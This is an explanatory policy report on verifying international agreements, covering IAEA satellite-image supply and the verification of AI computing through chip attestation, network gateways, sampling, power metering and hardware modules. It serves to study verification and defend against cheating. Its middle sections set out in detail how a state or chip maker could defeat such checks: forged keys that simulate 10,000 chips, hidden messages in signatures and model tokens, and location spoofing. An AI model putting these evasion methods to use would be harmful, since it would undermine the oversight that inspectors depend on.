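A contract that guarantees delivery would not protect the IAEA from a formal order, because a company must obey its own government first. It would be more useful against an informal request. The company could tell officials that complying would break the contract, and they would have to decide whether to issue a formal order, which somebody could examine.

The contract could also reduce the damage from a hold by requiring the supplier to keep photographing the site, report every refusal with a reason, and hand over the withheld images as soon as the restriction ended. The supplier could give the IAEA a hash of each image on the day it was taken. The hash would reveal nothing about the picture, but when the image arrived months later, the agency could check that nobody had altered it in the meantime.

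If governments exempted the IAEA from limits on satellite images, that would be a stronger guarantee than any promise from a company. Onoda and Rama suggested that states might agree on principles for supplying the agency with satellite data, since national laws could otherwise restrict what it bought. The exemption could be narrow, because the agency needs pictures of nuclear sites, not air bases, and a supplier could crop the images accordingly. Governments may be less willing to grant it when a nuclear site is itself a target, as Isfahan was. Inspectors would need images most at that point, but a government at war might fear that pictures of the damage would leak from the agency.

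### Satellites owned by an international body

In 1978 France proposed an International Satellite Monitoring Agency, which would have supplied images that no single government controlled. Onoda and Rama attribute the proposal's failure to political difficulties with creating a central agency. Neither the United States nor the Soviet Union backed the plan. They had the best spy satellites and little reason to give up that advantage.

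Satellites have become much cheaper since then. Iran acquired one in 2024 that a Chinese company had built and launched. Common Space, a non-profit organization co-founded by a former Maxar manager, wants to launch one for journalists and aid workers. Besides money, it needs a base in a country outside US control and safeguards against misuse of the pictures. An international body would probably face similar problems.

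Lower costs make the French idea more practical, but the objection that defeated it remains. The governments that would have to approve an IAEA satellite include those that now decide what their companies may sell. The agency also struggles to collect the contributions its members already owe. A single satellite would not replace commercial suppliers, because it would pass over a given site only occasionally and at times the host could predict. It would be most valuable during a hold like Planet's, because no government could block its images and even one a week would let inspectors see whether a tunnel entrance had opened. The agency would still have to buy the satellite and make sure that the builder had not kept a way to switch it off.

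## How AI-chip attestation works and what the chip maker controls

Satellites can photograph a data centre and its cooling equipment but can't show what its computers are calculating, so if rival states agreed to limit AI, inspectors would need another source of information. AI chips could provide this, because some can already sign reports about their own identity and software. But the company that designs a chip also controls most of what makes its reports believable.

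### What an AI agreement would need to know

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the inspectorate's task in two. The inspectorate has to confirm that declared computing was what the state said it was, for example that a model came from the declared training run and got the declared safety test results. It also has to confirm that nobody is secretly doing large-scale computing, which the paper defines as thousands of AI chips running for several months, in either a known data centre or a hidden one.

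The inspectorate therefore has to know where the chips are, what they are running, and how much computing each training run used. Inspectors can check the computing used by accounting for the chips' hours. Suppose an agreement bans training runs of more than 10²⁵ operations, and a data centre has 10,000 chips that each perform about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second. The chips can supply up to 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days. If inspectors have verified records for 5 million, the other 2.2 million could have supplied about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the limit. Four months with the same gap would leave enough unverified computing for a banned run.

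Scher and Thiergart warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that such arguments are hard to make conclusive. Developers can split a training run among several sites, so the inspectorate may have to monitor quite small data centres and add up the gaps across them.

Inspectors could start counting chips in data centres immediately, but a count does not show what the chips are running. Few states would let a rival's experts read the code of their best models to find out. Remote attestation is attractive because a chip could provide some of this information from a distance without revealing the model. Baker and colleagues think features built into chips could offer more transparency than any other method. Companies already use some of these features for ordinary cybersecurity.

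### One attestation from start to finish

Nvidia, the leading American designer of AI chips, introduced attestation on its H100 data-centre chip and kept it in the later Blackwell generation. The intended user is a customer such as a hospital that rents a chip from a cloud company and wants to know that it is genuine and properly configured before sending it patient records. With an inspectorate in the hospital's place, an attestation would go like this:

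1. **Key.** During manufacture, the chip receives its own private key, fixed in the hardware. The chip can sign with this key but should never reveal it.
2. **Certificate.** Nvidia signs a certificate stating that the matching public key belongs to a genuine chip. A short chain of certificates connects it to Nvidia's root key.
3. **Measurement.** When the chip starts up, permanent code inside it checks that Nvidia signed the firmware, the built-in software that runs the chip. The chip also calculates hashes of the firmware and of important settings. Engineers call these hashes measurements.
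4. **Challenge.** The inspectorate sends the chip a new random number, which rules out replaying an old report.
5. **Report.** The chip signs the measurements and the random number together.
6. **Comparison.** The inspectorate follows the certificates up to the root key, confirms that Nvidia has not revoked any of them, and checks the signature and the random number. It then compares the measurements with a list of approved values.

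Nvidia runs an online service that does the comparison, and it also publishes software for customers who prefer to do it themselves. These customers still rely on Nvidia's root certificate, and they normally get the approved values from Nvidia as well.

A valid report identifies the chip and its firmware, but not the AI model or the number of operations. To determine those, somebody would have to interpret an accurate log of the chip's work, kept by the approved firmware. Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems, because an operator could disguise a forbidden training run as something else.

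### Who controls each step

Nvidia designs its chips but does not manufacture them. The factory, or foundry, usually belongs to the Taiwanese company TSMC, so a third government has some influence over the supply chain.

| Step | Who controls it | What a government could demand |
|---|---|---|
| Key | Nvidia, with the companies that make and test the chip | Copies of private keys, or keys that it can predict |
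| Certificate | Nvidia | Certificates for keys that are not in any real chip |
| Measurement | Nvidia, which designs the start-up code and signs the firmware | Signed firmware with a hidden function |
| Challenge | The inspectorate | Very little |
| Report | The data centre's operator, who can block or redirect it | That the operator withhold it |
| Comparison | Nvidia or the inspectorate, depending on who runs the check | A false list of approved values, or a genuine chip marked as revoked |

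The inspectorate fully controls only the challenge, which protects against the reuse of old reports but nothing else. Under the IAEA's definition, the private key would be a security-critical component. The root key would be even more critical, but it stays at the supplier's headquarters, where an inspector would never see it.

The foundry has less power than the designer. It could not sign a certificate. It could alter a circuit, but examiners with an electron microscope might notice. The designer can hide a function in the original plans or sign new firmware years after the sale.

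A government's power to force a company to do this is partly untested. In 2016 a court ordered Apple, at the FBI's request, to write software that would weaken the lock on one iPhone. Apple refused, and the FBI found another way into the phone before higher courts could decide. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organizations to assist state intelligence work. A government may not need to compel a company if it owns it, as the intelligence services that weakened Crypto AG's machines did.

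### Ten thousand chips that do not exist

Suppose the United States has declared 10,000 Nvidia chips at a data centre in Nevada and promised to use them only for small jobs, but secretly wants to train a large model there. Officials generate 10,000 private keys on an ordinary server and have Nvidia sign a certificate for each. The server runs software that imitates the chips, and the operator sends it the inspectorate's challenges while the real chips train the model.

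| What the inspectorate checks | What the server does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The certificate leads to Nvidia's root key | Presents a certificate that Nvidia really signed | Pass |
| Nvidia has not revoked the certificate | Nothing, because Nvidia lists it as valid | Pass |
| The random number is the one just sent | Copies it into the report | Pass |
| The signature is valid | Signs with the certified private key | Pass |
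| The firmware is an approved version | Copies the hashes from the approved list | Pass |
| The log shows only small jobs | Invents such a log | Pass |

The cryptography is intact. The only false statement is Nvidia's claim that each key belongs to a real chip, which the inspectorate cannot test mathematically. A visit might not help either, because inspectors would count 10,000 chips in the building and have 10,000 valid reports.

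Without the designer's help, a host would have to extract a private key from a real chip for every chip it wanted to imitate, unless it found a flaw that exposed many keys at once. The designer's government needs only 10,000 signatures, which a computer can produce in minutes.

The inspectorate could make the fraud harder by recording each chip's public key when the chip was first installed, with inspectors present. A second certificate for the same serial number would then stand out. Nvidia could also be required to enter every certificate in a public log, so that other governments could compare the total with the number of chips the foundry had made. With both measures, the United States would have to prepare the deception earlier, for example by keeping copies of the original keys at manufacture. The inspectorate would still have to trust Nvidia not to have kept such copies.

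### What each side would have to fear

If the chips are in Nevada, the supplier's government is also the host and wants to hide its own violation. If the same chips were in China, the supplier's government would have other temptations.

The chip maker might want to use attestation reports to spy. Nvidia's chips sign their reports with an elliptic-curve version of the Digital Signature Algorithm, which could carry the kind of hidden message that Simmons discovered. A 384-bit signing key leaves room for up to 48 bytes per signature. Stealing a one-terabyte model this way would be impractical because it would take about 20 billion signatures. But a 32-byte encryption key would fit in a single report, and a spy with that key could decrypt a copy of the model obtained elsewhere. No evidence suggests that Nvidia's chips do this, but a Chinese operator could not rule it out by reading the reports.

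The United States might also want to disable the chips in a crisis. It could forbid Nvidia to supply firmware updates, or have the company revoke the chips' certificates so that all their attestation reports fail verification. Baker and colleagues advise caution about any verification mechanism that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action. This requirement would restrain the use of an off switch that the parties had agreed to, but wouldn't prevent the use of a hidden one.

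The last danger is a false accusation, which Simmons also considered for seismic stations. With copies of the private keys, the United States could forge a report that chips in China had run a forbidden training job. China could also plausibly call a genuine report a forgery, and the signature would give other governments little help in deciding whom to believe.

The United States would have the same doubts about Huawei, the Chinese company that designs rival AI chips. If a Chinese data centre used Huawei chips that attested under a Huawei root key, the chips' reports would give the United States little more assurance than a declaration from the Chinese government. Using Huawei chips would reduce China's worries about spying or a remote shutdown, but would make the United States more worried about hidden violations.

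Using suppliers from both countries would help less with AI chips than it does with satellite images. An American chip and a Chinese chip each produce reports only on their own work, so one chip's reports can't be used to check the other's.

### Attackers who own the building

Even an honest chip maker could not guarantee that its chips would withstand a physical attack by the host. Researchers with physical access to machines have broken commercial attestation systems several times, sometimes in ways that let them produce false reports. Some manufacturers do not promise protection against such attacks. That may be acceptable to a customer worried about hackers or a dishonest technician, but under an AI agreement the attacker could be a host with plenty of time and a nation's resources, which is the kind of adversary the IAEA's security reviewers assume.

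Scher and Thiergart assume such an adversary. They ask how the United States and China could each verify that the other was following an agreement, and they warn that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against well-resourced states. They say that computing equipment trusted by both sides would be "a tall order". Each side would have to rule out a backdoor in equipment that the other had designed or handled.

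Baker and colleagues likewise list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for on-chip verification. They identify several pieces of hardware work that somebody still has to do:

- **Checking the chip against its design.** Examiners need a reliable way to compare a scan of a finished chip with the code that engineers wrote to describe it, and not only with the factory layout.
- **Building security parts that outsiders can inspect.** The start-up checks, the protection of data in use and the tamper protection all need open, thoroughly reviewed designs.
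- **Getting chip makers to use them.** A good open design is no help until it is in the leading AI chips, and states might have to replace insecure chips that are already in service.

They conclude that people will probably be able to get around technical verification, whether on the chip or beside it, until this kind of work has made substantial progress. But drawing on the literature and 18 expert interviews, they also found a plausible way to address every problem they identified. These findings justify funding the research, but they don't justify basing an agreement on today's chips.

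### China's questions about the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, an internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in its H20, a less powerful chip designed to comply with US export limits. A backdoor is a hidden way to access or control a system. The regulator published no technical evidence that the chip had one.

But it had reason to ask, because two months earlier members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which called for tracking the location of exported AI chips. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* suggests that the bill fuelled the Chinese concerns. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or "kill switches" and argued that adding them would be a bad idea. Transformer points out that the most discussed form of location checking doesn't require a backdoor or a kill switch.

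Nvidia had a strong commercial reason to tell the truth, because it could have lost customers in many countries if a backdoor had been discovered. Still, nobody outside the company could confirm its denial, which also could not guarantee that a future government would not require a backdoor or that later firmware would not contain one. China also had a commercial motive for its accusation, since doubts about American chips help Chinese chip makers. Both the accusation and the denial were plausible, and neither side offered a test that could have shown which was true.

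### Measuring distance with a signed reply

Transformer explains how officials could check a chip's location from the time it takes to answer. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip returns a signed reply. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives after *t* milliseconds, the chip can be at most

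150 × *t* kilometres

away. Suppose a customer says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark there gets a reply in 4 milliseconds. The chip is within 600 kilometres. It cannot be in Shenzhen, roughly 2,500 kilometres away, because a reply from there would take almost 17 milliseconds even at the speed of light. A slow reply is less informative, since ordinary network delays could also explain it.

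The method does not reveal the chip's exact position or the data it is processing. It also seems cheap. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a research group, estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers at about $25,000 each per year, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. A demonstration on H100 chips used servers that Google already rents out. According to a security expert quoted by Transformer, Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key.

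An inspectorate that ran its own landmarks could measure the distance without trusting Nvidia, but it would still have to trust that the reply came from the chip it identified. Scher and Thiergart call protecting the private key the main security problem for this reason. A smuggler who extracted the key could send the chip to Shenzhen and leave a small computer in Kuala Lumpur to answer the challenges. Nvidia's government could likewise answer them with a simulated chip. A landmark also provides no information about a chip that never answers, so the inspectorate would need a complete list of chips from the factory onwards.

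### The Chip Security Act and Chinese purchases in late 2026

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips sent abroad. Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the department could choose among several mechanisms, and that periodic visits by auditors would satisfy the requirement. An owner who knew when the auditors were coming could move chips before they arrived, so Rehman reasonably argues for random inspections.

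The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", but Nvidia's engineers apparently disagreed. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) cites an interview in which Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, said company representatives had told him "of course we can do this", though never in writing. Both positions could be partly right, because making a chip report its location is much easier than making it report reliably when its owner wants to cheat.

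Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence tool lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool for companies outside the United States that specialize in renting out AI chips, known as "neoclouds". The tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, and its records are for audits by the US Commerce Department. *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that described the wider programme as a shift from Nvidia's earlier opposition to tighter controls. When the tool was introduced in December 2025, Nvidia would not say whether it could prevent smuggling, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

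Three days after the announcement, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). In 2025 he had said there was no evidence of any diversion.

The same day, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Congress had yet to vote on the package. One of the other bills would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. Beijing had condemned the plan in July as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

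China's legal access to Nvidia chips had meanwhile opened and then narrowed again. According to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026), President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let approved Chinese customers buy the H200, a chip one generation behind Blackwell, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the US government. The Commerce Department began considering licences case by case in January 2026. Faisal reports that by December Nvidia had stopped selling the licensed H200s and told investors to expect no revenue from China, although it had earned $2.4 billion there in the latest quarter from less advanced chips.

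An inspectorate working in China would therefore find legally bought Nvidia chips, Chinese chips, and smuggled Nvidia chips whose owners had a strong reason to keep them from responding to a landmark server. It would need its own records and landmarks, because Fleet Intelligence serves US audits. The Chip Security Act would not help it check chips in the United States, because the committee's text covers only chips in foreign countries.

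## Ways to verify AI computing without relying on the chip maker

An inspectorate that can't trust an AI chip's signed reports can still learn what the chip has been doing by recording the data entering and leaving the building, measuring electricity use, repeating some of the work on its own computers, and questioning the staff. Most of these methods don't need the chip maker's root key. But someone still has to guard the building, make the recording devices, and find any data centres that the host hasn't declared.

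### Recording the traffic

The results of a secret training run are of little use until they leave the data centre, and they normally leave by cable. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a gateway on every cable between an AI data centre and the outside world. It would work like this:

1. The gateway overwrites the parts of each data packet that could hide a message, and releases packets on a fixed schedule so that their timing can't carry one either.
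2. It calculates a hash of the content and sends only the hash to the inspectorate.
3. The host stores the content.
4. Later, the inspectorate picks some hashes, and the host has to supply the matching content to a secure computer, which checks it without showing it to the inspectors.

Each side supplies the processors it relies on, so neither has to trust the other's. Glass splitters copy the light in the cables, so the host can recalculate every hash and confirm that the inspectorate receives nothing else. When the gateway needs random numbers, each side's device commits to a number before seeing the other's, and the gateway combines the two. Neither side can then choose the random number alone, which Simmons's hidden messages depended on.

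Both sides still have to trust the guards and the building's physical security, because a concealed radio would bypass the gateway. A gateway also can't detect work whose results stay inside the data centre, or any work in a data centre without a gateway.

The host could also hide data in the AI's answers. A language model produces text in word fragments called tokens, and small variations in its calculations let the host hide about 0.1 bits per token, even if inspectors repeat the calculation. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 200,000 chips running at full capacity could leak 40 million bits a second this way, enough to leak a one-terabyte model in under three days. Faking hardware failures would leak only about 1,000 bits a day.

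The gateway's designers expect a demonstration version to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The full design is untested. Their software simulation handled 39 million bits a second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 billion. But other engineers have built hardware that cleans packets at that higher speed.

### Repeating some of the work

A matching hash shows that the host hasn't changed a record since the gateway saw it, but the record may have been false from the start. In a 2026 working paper, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya proposes rerunning a random sample of the recorded computations.

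Suppose the host has declared a model that multiplies its input by 3 and adds 1. (A real model does billions of such steps.) The inspectorate already has a hash of the model, so the host can't substitute another one later.

| Request | Recorded input | Recorded output | Declared model's output when re-run | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7 | 7 | Yes |
| 2 | 5 | 16 | 16 | Yes |
| 3 | 4 | 21 | 13 | No |

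The declared model did not produce the third answer. An undeclared model that multiplies by 5 and adds 1 could have.

A more careful host would answer every request with the declared model but exaggerate how long the work took. Suppose its log shows 1,000 chips answering requests for 24 hours. If re-running a sample suggests the work needed only 6 hours, the other 18,000 chip-hours are unexplained and could have gone into training a secret model.

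If one record in 1,000 is false, checking 3,000 random records gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre, so the workload stays manageable. But if the host hides one forbidden request among a million honest ones, the same 3,000 checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. Sampling is therefore much better at detecting large-scale cheating than a single misuse.

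Honest records can also fail the test because computers round their results. If a machine keeps three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 and then adding another 4 gives 1,000, but adding the two 4s together first gives 1,010. AI chips add long lists of numbers in an order that depends on how they divide up the work. Cankaya proposes that the host log the details that determine this order, such as the type of chip, the software version and the number of requests processed together. An early test reproduced a small model's calculations exactly.

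A mismatch could still come from a software error or a stray bit flip. The parties would need to agree beforehand how to investigate mismatches, or a cheating host could blame every one on such a fault.

### Where to run the checks

The checking computers would handle the host's models and its customers' data. *Verification for International AI Governance*, published in Oxford in 2025 by Harack, Trager and colleagues, proposes a neutral data centre that the parties build, maintain and guard together. The centre would check the host's data without letting either side read it.

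Their report describes two ways of producing the records to check. One uses the security features already in AI chips, so the inspectorate would still rely on the chip maker. The other uses new devices in the network. The parties could run both, so that a dishonest chip maker would also have to get past devices it hadn't made.

Cankaya would keep the data on three small, isolated computer clusters in the host's building. The host, the inspectorate and a third party would each trust one of them. All three clusters would receive the same data, and no result would leave unless their outputs matched.

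The clusters would still need powerful AI chips to repeat the work, and the suspected supplier may have made those chips. Cankaya proposes giving the powerful chip the inputs but not the answer the host claimed, so that a compromised chip can't just copy it. A simple, trusted processor then compares the chip's answer with the host's.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which would confirm a computation without revealing the model, could eventually replace the checking cluster. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), they don't depend on trusted hardware, but they require a lot of computation. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one chip to prove a single pass through a model with 13 billion parameters. At that rate, 3,000 checks would take the chip about four weeks, and leading models are much larger.

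Harack and colleagues think engineers could design, build and install narrow-purpose network devices in as little as several months. They expect the whole system to take longer, and say states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They also acknowledge many unanswered questions about what the network scheme would cost.

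### Power meters and slow connections

The inspectorate can also check the host's log against the data centre's electricity use. A data centre with 10,000 H100-class chips draws roughly 10 megawatts. If the log shows half of them idle for a week but the meter stays close to 10 megawatts, the log is probably false.

A power reading doesn't reveal what the chips were calculating. Scher and Thiergart doubt that inspectors could reliably classify a job by its power use if a state were trying to disguise it. They think this might become feasible if the host gave inspectors temporary access to its code to learn what different jobs look like. The inspectorate would also have to trust the meters and the people guarding them. According to Baker and colleagues, the remaining work includes suitable sensors and better estimates of how much power a job should use.

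The parties could also limit what the chips can do. Chips training a large model together have to exchange huge amounts of data, while the text of an answer is tiny. Scher and Thiergart suggest dividing a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. The groups could answer questions but couldn't efficiently join a large training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, but inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a faster cable.

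### A module beside each chip

*Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2024) proposes a more ambitious device, usually called FlexHEG. A tamper-proof enclosure holds the AI chip and a small processor that sits between the chip and the outside world. The processor can monitor the data going in and out, count operations, and block a computation that breaks the agreed rules. It can also sign a statement that a training run stayed below a limit, without revealing anything else about the run. If someone breaks into the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and permanently disables the AI chip.

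The design would be public, but the parties would still have to trust that each module matched it and that nobody could defeat the enclosure. Companies already sell strong enclosures for small security processors, and nobody has publicly broken the best current ones. It is unclear whether they would withstand an attack by a state's laboratory. An AI chip would also be harder to enclose because it gives off far more heat than those processors.

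The module's usefulness also depends on where it is installed. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, consider the network card especially promising because data pass through it on the way to other servers and another manufacturer can supply it. Amazon, for example, already fits its own network cards to Nvidia systems. A module away from the main data path would be easier to install but also easier to feed false readings. In either case, chips without a module would not be monitored.

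Building the module into new chips would be more secure but much slower than adding it to existing ones:

| Approach | Estimated time | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Module built into new chips | 1 to 4 years to change the leading designs, and 3.7 to 7.9 years until the new chips displace the old | Petrie and Aarne |
| Module added to existing chips | Less than 2 years to design and test one version, plus installation | Scher and Thiergart |
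| Narrow-purpose network devices | Perhaps several months, including installation | Harack and colleagues |

These estimates aren't directly comparable, because the two years for an add-on module cover only the work needed to produce a tested design, not the installation of working modules in every data centre. But an add-on avoids the wait for old chips to become obsolete, which accounts for 2.7 to 3.9 years of the longest estimate. All these figures come from people who favour verification and may be optimistic. In 2025 Petrie and Aarne set a goal of large-scale deployment by 2027, which now looks very unlikely.

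Petrie and Aarne guess that AI developers would ordinarily find an extra cost of 1 or 2 per cent a significant burden. They guess that this threshold would be 5 per cent if regulations required the modules and 20 per cent if there were high-level support.

### Designs from both sides

A published design can still contain a subtle weakness that its designers put there on purpose. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest designing the module jointly from scratch, with engineers from each side justifying every choice to the other. This would make a deliberate flaw harder to introduce, but rivals would have to work together closely for a long time.

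If they can't, each side could build its own processor to the same specification. Everything would pass through both, and the device would lock if their outputs differed. A backdoor in the American processor would then achieve nothing unless the Chinese one had a matching backdoor. The two processors would need an enclosure that both sides trust, which could be one side's enclosure inside the other's. In Aarne and Petrie's example, the total overhead rises from 5 to 10 per cent.

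The drawback is that either side could disable the other's chips by making its own processor give a wrong answer. Petrie and Aarne suggest adding a third processor to allow a majority vote, but the parties would have to agree on who should make it.

Inspectors would still need to open some finished modules. Aarne and Petrie suggest thoroughly testing about one device in 1,000 and examining some of those under a microscope. They also want each customer to receive a random assortment, so that nobody could direct a batch of altered devices to a particular data centre.

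| Altered devices | Chance that at least one is in the sample |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 100 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.1% |

This sampling rate offers some protection against a secret training run, which would need many altered devices, but almost none against theft, because a single altered device might be enough to extract a powerful model.

The examiners also have to recognize the alteration. Researchers have hidden malicious changes in the chemical treatment of a chip's silicon without altering its layout. Cankaya considers such changes nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Ilhan, Withers and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* that no single technique gives enough protection, and they recommend combining several.

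### Inspections, inventories and informants

Some checks need no new electronics. Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and install cameras to check that none leave. Aarne and Petrie propose registering every relevant chip, data centre, chip factory and major piece of chip-making equipment, and inspecting each type at random. For chips with no security module, inspectors would mainly confirm that the registered owner still has them and hasn't assembled them into a secret cluster.

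An inventory of new chips is feasible because few companies can make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) notes that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print the circuits. Existing chips are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world had 20.2 million leading AI chips and linked 15.7 million to an owner. It located the data centres of only 15 per cent, although it was looking only for large data centres.

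Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, enough to run 10,000 H100-class chips. At the speed assumed earlier, 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second per chip, those chips could complete a run of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days. A site with a tenth as many chips could do it in less than ten months and might look like an ordinary building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that, as the amount of computing needed for a violation falls, finding hidden data centres will become impractical before the other parts of verification do.

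Workers at a hidden site could reveal it through whistleblowing or interviews. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, and both methods have precedents. But they may fail if only a few loyal employees know about the site, or if those employees lie well. Intelligence agencies can investigate without the host's permission, but their evidence is harder for other countries to check, as the IAEA learned when it relied on American satellite images of North Korea.

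### Which methods fail together

Baker and colleagues describe six "largely independent" layers of verification. Independence matters because a host has to defeat every layer to avoid detection. If three layers each have a 30 per cent chance of missing a violation, and their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 2.7 per cent. If there is also a 10 per cent chance that one corrupt supplier or guard service disables all three, that chance rises to about 12 per cent.

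| Layer | Could a dishonest chip maker defeat it alone? | What else could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | Yes | A physical attack by the host |
| Network recorders | No, unless it also makes the recorders | A hidden connection that bypasses them |
| Power and other sensors | No, unless the checking cluster trusts its chips | Tampering with the sensors |
| Whistleblowers | No | Loyalty or intimidation |
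| Interviews | No | Well-prepared lies |
| National intelligence | No | Good concealment, or a government that withholds what it knows |

How independent the layers are depends on the details of the equipment. Nvidia makes network cards as well as AI chips, so a recorder built into an Nvidia card would depend on the company it was supposed to check. Network recorders and power sensors can also fail together if the same guards protect them or the same cluster analyses their data. Whistleblower programmes and interviews often depend on the same employees.

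A better combination might use network recorders from several countries, a checking cluster designed to work even if its own AI chips can't be trusted, and interviews with former employees of the company. It would still depend on finding the data centre.

### Rules for the inspectorate

An AI inspectorate could write protections against its suppliers into its procurement rules. Some of these protections have precedents at the IAEA, and researchers have proposed others. The rest are inferences from the cases described earlier.

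| Rule | Status |
|---|---|
| Create its own signing keys, and load them only after the host has examined the device | Inference |
| Record every AI chip's public key at installation, with inspectors present | Inference |
| Use recorders and checking computers from several suppliers, including ones that each side trusts | Published proposal |
| Assess an instrument's vulnerabilities before relying on it, using experts from a state that didn't develop it | Existing IAEA practice |
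| Have teams from both rival states make separate assessments | Inference |
| Approve every software update, and normally install it | Existing IAEA practice for shared equipment |
| Require several parties to sign each update | Published proposal |
| Keep identical spares under joint seal | Published proposal for warhead instruments; inference for AI |
| Refuse to rely on equipment that hasn't passed its tests | Existing IAEA practice |
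| Switch off chips that it can't verify | Published proposal |

The inspectorate could generate keys for its own recorders, but it couldn't replace the key fixed inside an Nvidia chip. It should therefore treat that chip's reports as supporting evidence, much as the IAEA uses unauthenticated data to check for consistency.

Who can approve an update depends on how many signatures the parties require. Suppose the United States and China each appoint two signers, and a neutral country appoints one. If three signatures are enough, one side and the neutral signer could impose an update on the other side. If four are required, every update needs at least one signature from each side, so either side could block an urgent security fix.

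Under Petrie and colleagues' scheme, chips might have to install an update every three months or stop working. They suggest preventing coercion by letting owners return to a permanently approved version with a few basic rules. That version would need strict limits, or a host could block updates to escape newer rules.

Spare parts would reduce a supplier government's leverage. If the United States stopped exporting a network recorder, an inspectorate with two years of spares could keep working while it found another source. It should store the spares in more than one country. It should also open and inspect a few at random, because a design flaw would affect the spares too.

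The right to reject equipment is useful only if rejection has consequences. Otherwise the host could supply bad equipment and continue computing unobserved. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors who can't verify how chips are being used have them switched off, and keep checking that the chips stay off. A host that lost computing time whenever its equipment was rejected would have good reason to supply equipment that passed.

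### Cost, secrecy and collusion

Governments may object to the cost. Cankaya thinks the equipment would have to cost less than 10 per cent of the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent. For a data centre with $10 billion of hardware, 1 per cent is $100 million. Nobody can confirm that these targets can be met until somebody builds the equipment. Random sampling should keep computing costs down, but it doesn't reduce the number of cables that need recorders or buildings that need guards.

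Secrecy is a harder problem, because the inspectorate's devices would process the host's most valuable data. Cankaya warns that even a few leaked bits could matter. A malicious device could reveal one bit each time it deliberately failed, so 256 failures could give away an encryption key. The parties could agree on a maximum number of faults and investigate any device that exceeded it. Some governments may still refuse to give a rival's processor access to their best model, even if the wiring carefully limits what it can send.

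A government might also object that the equipment won't be ready in time. Scher and Thiergart say that physical access can often substitute for missing technology. An agreement could therefore start with inspections and inventories, despite their limits, and add network devices later.

Duplicate processors don't protect other countries if the United States and China collude. The two rivals would have little reason to hide each other's violations, but they might cooperate to restrict everyone else's computing. A third processor or checking cluster from another country would make this harder.

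Few factories can make advanced chips, so two rival AI chips may come from the same one. This is a problem for any rule that requires several suppliers. Harack and colleagues point out that most monitoring devices don't need the most advanced chips. Older factories could make them, and rival states might supervise production together. This would protect the monitoring devices, but the AI chips would still come from very few places.

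### Prototypes and official interest

Engineers have tested parts of these systems, but nobody has published a test of a complete one against a determined state. In 2024 Petrie and colleagues described work on an open-source FlexHEG prototype costing less than $5,000 per unit, most of it for the AI processor. They did not intend it to meet all their security requirements. By 2025 another prototype used detailed power measurements.

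Amodo Design, a British engineering company, has run early tests of verifiably wiping a computer's memory, which could show that no secret model remained in it. It is also investigating whether optical splitters work at the connection speeds used inside data centres. Another team has demonstrated an AI inspector that used power, memory and temperature readings to tell training from ordinary use.

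*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls the security features on Nvidia's chips the most relevant available, but concludes that using them to verify AI work still requires research and development. Oxford's Hardware AI Governance Lab expected to publish its first design profile for governance hardware in late 2026.

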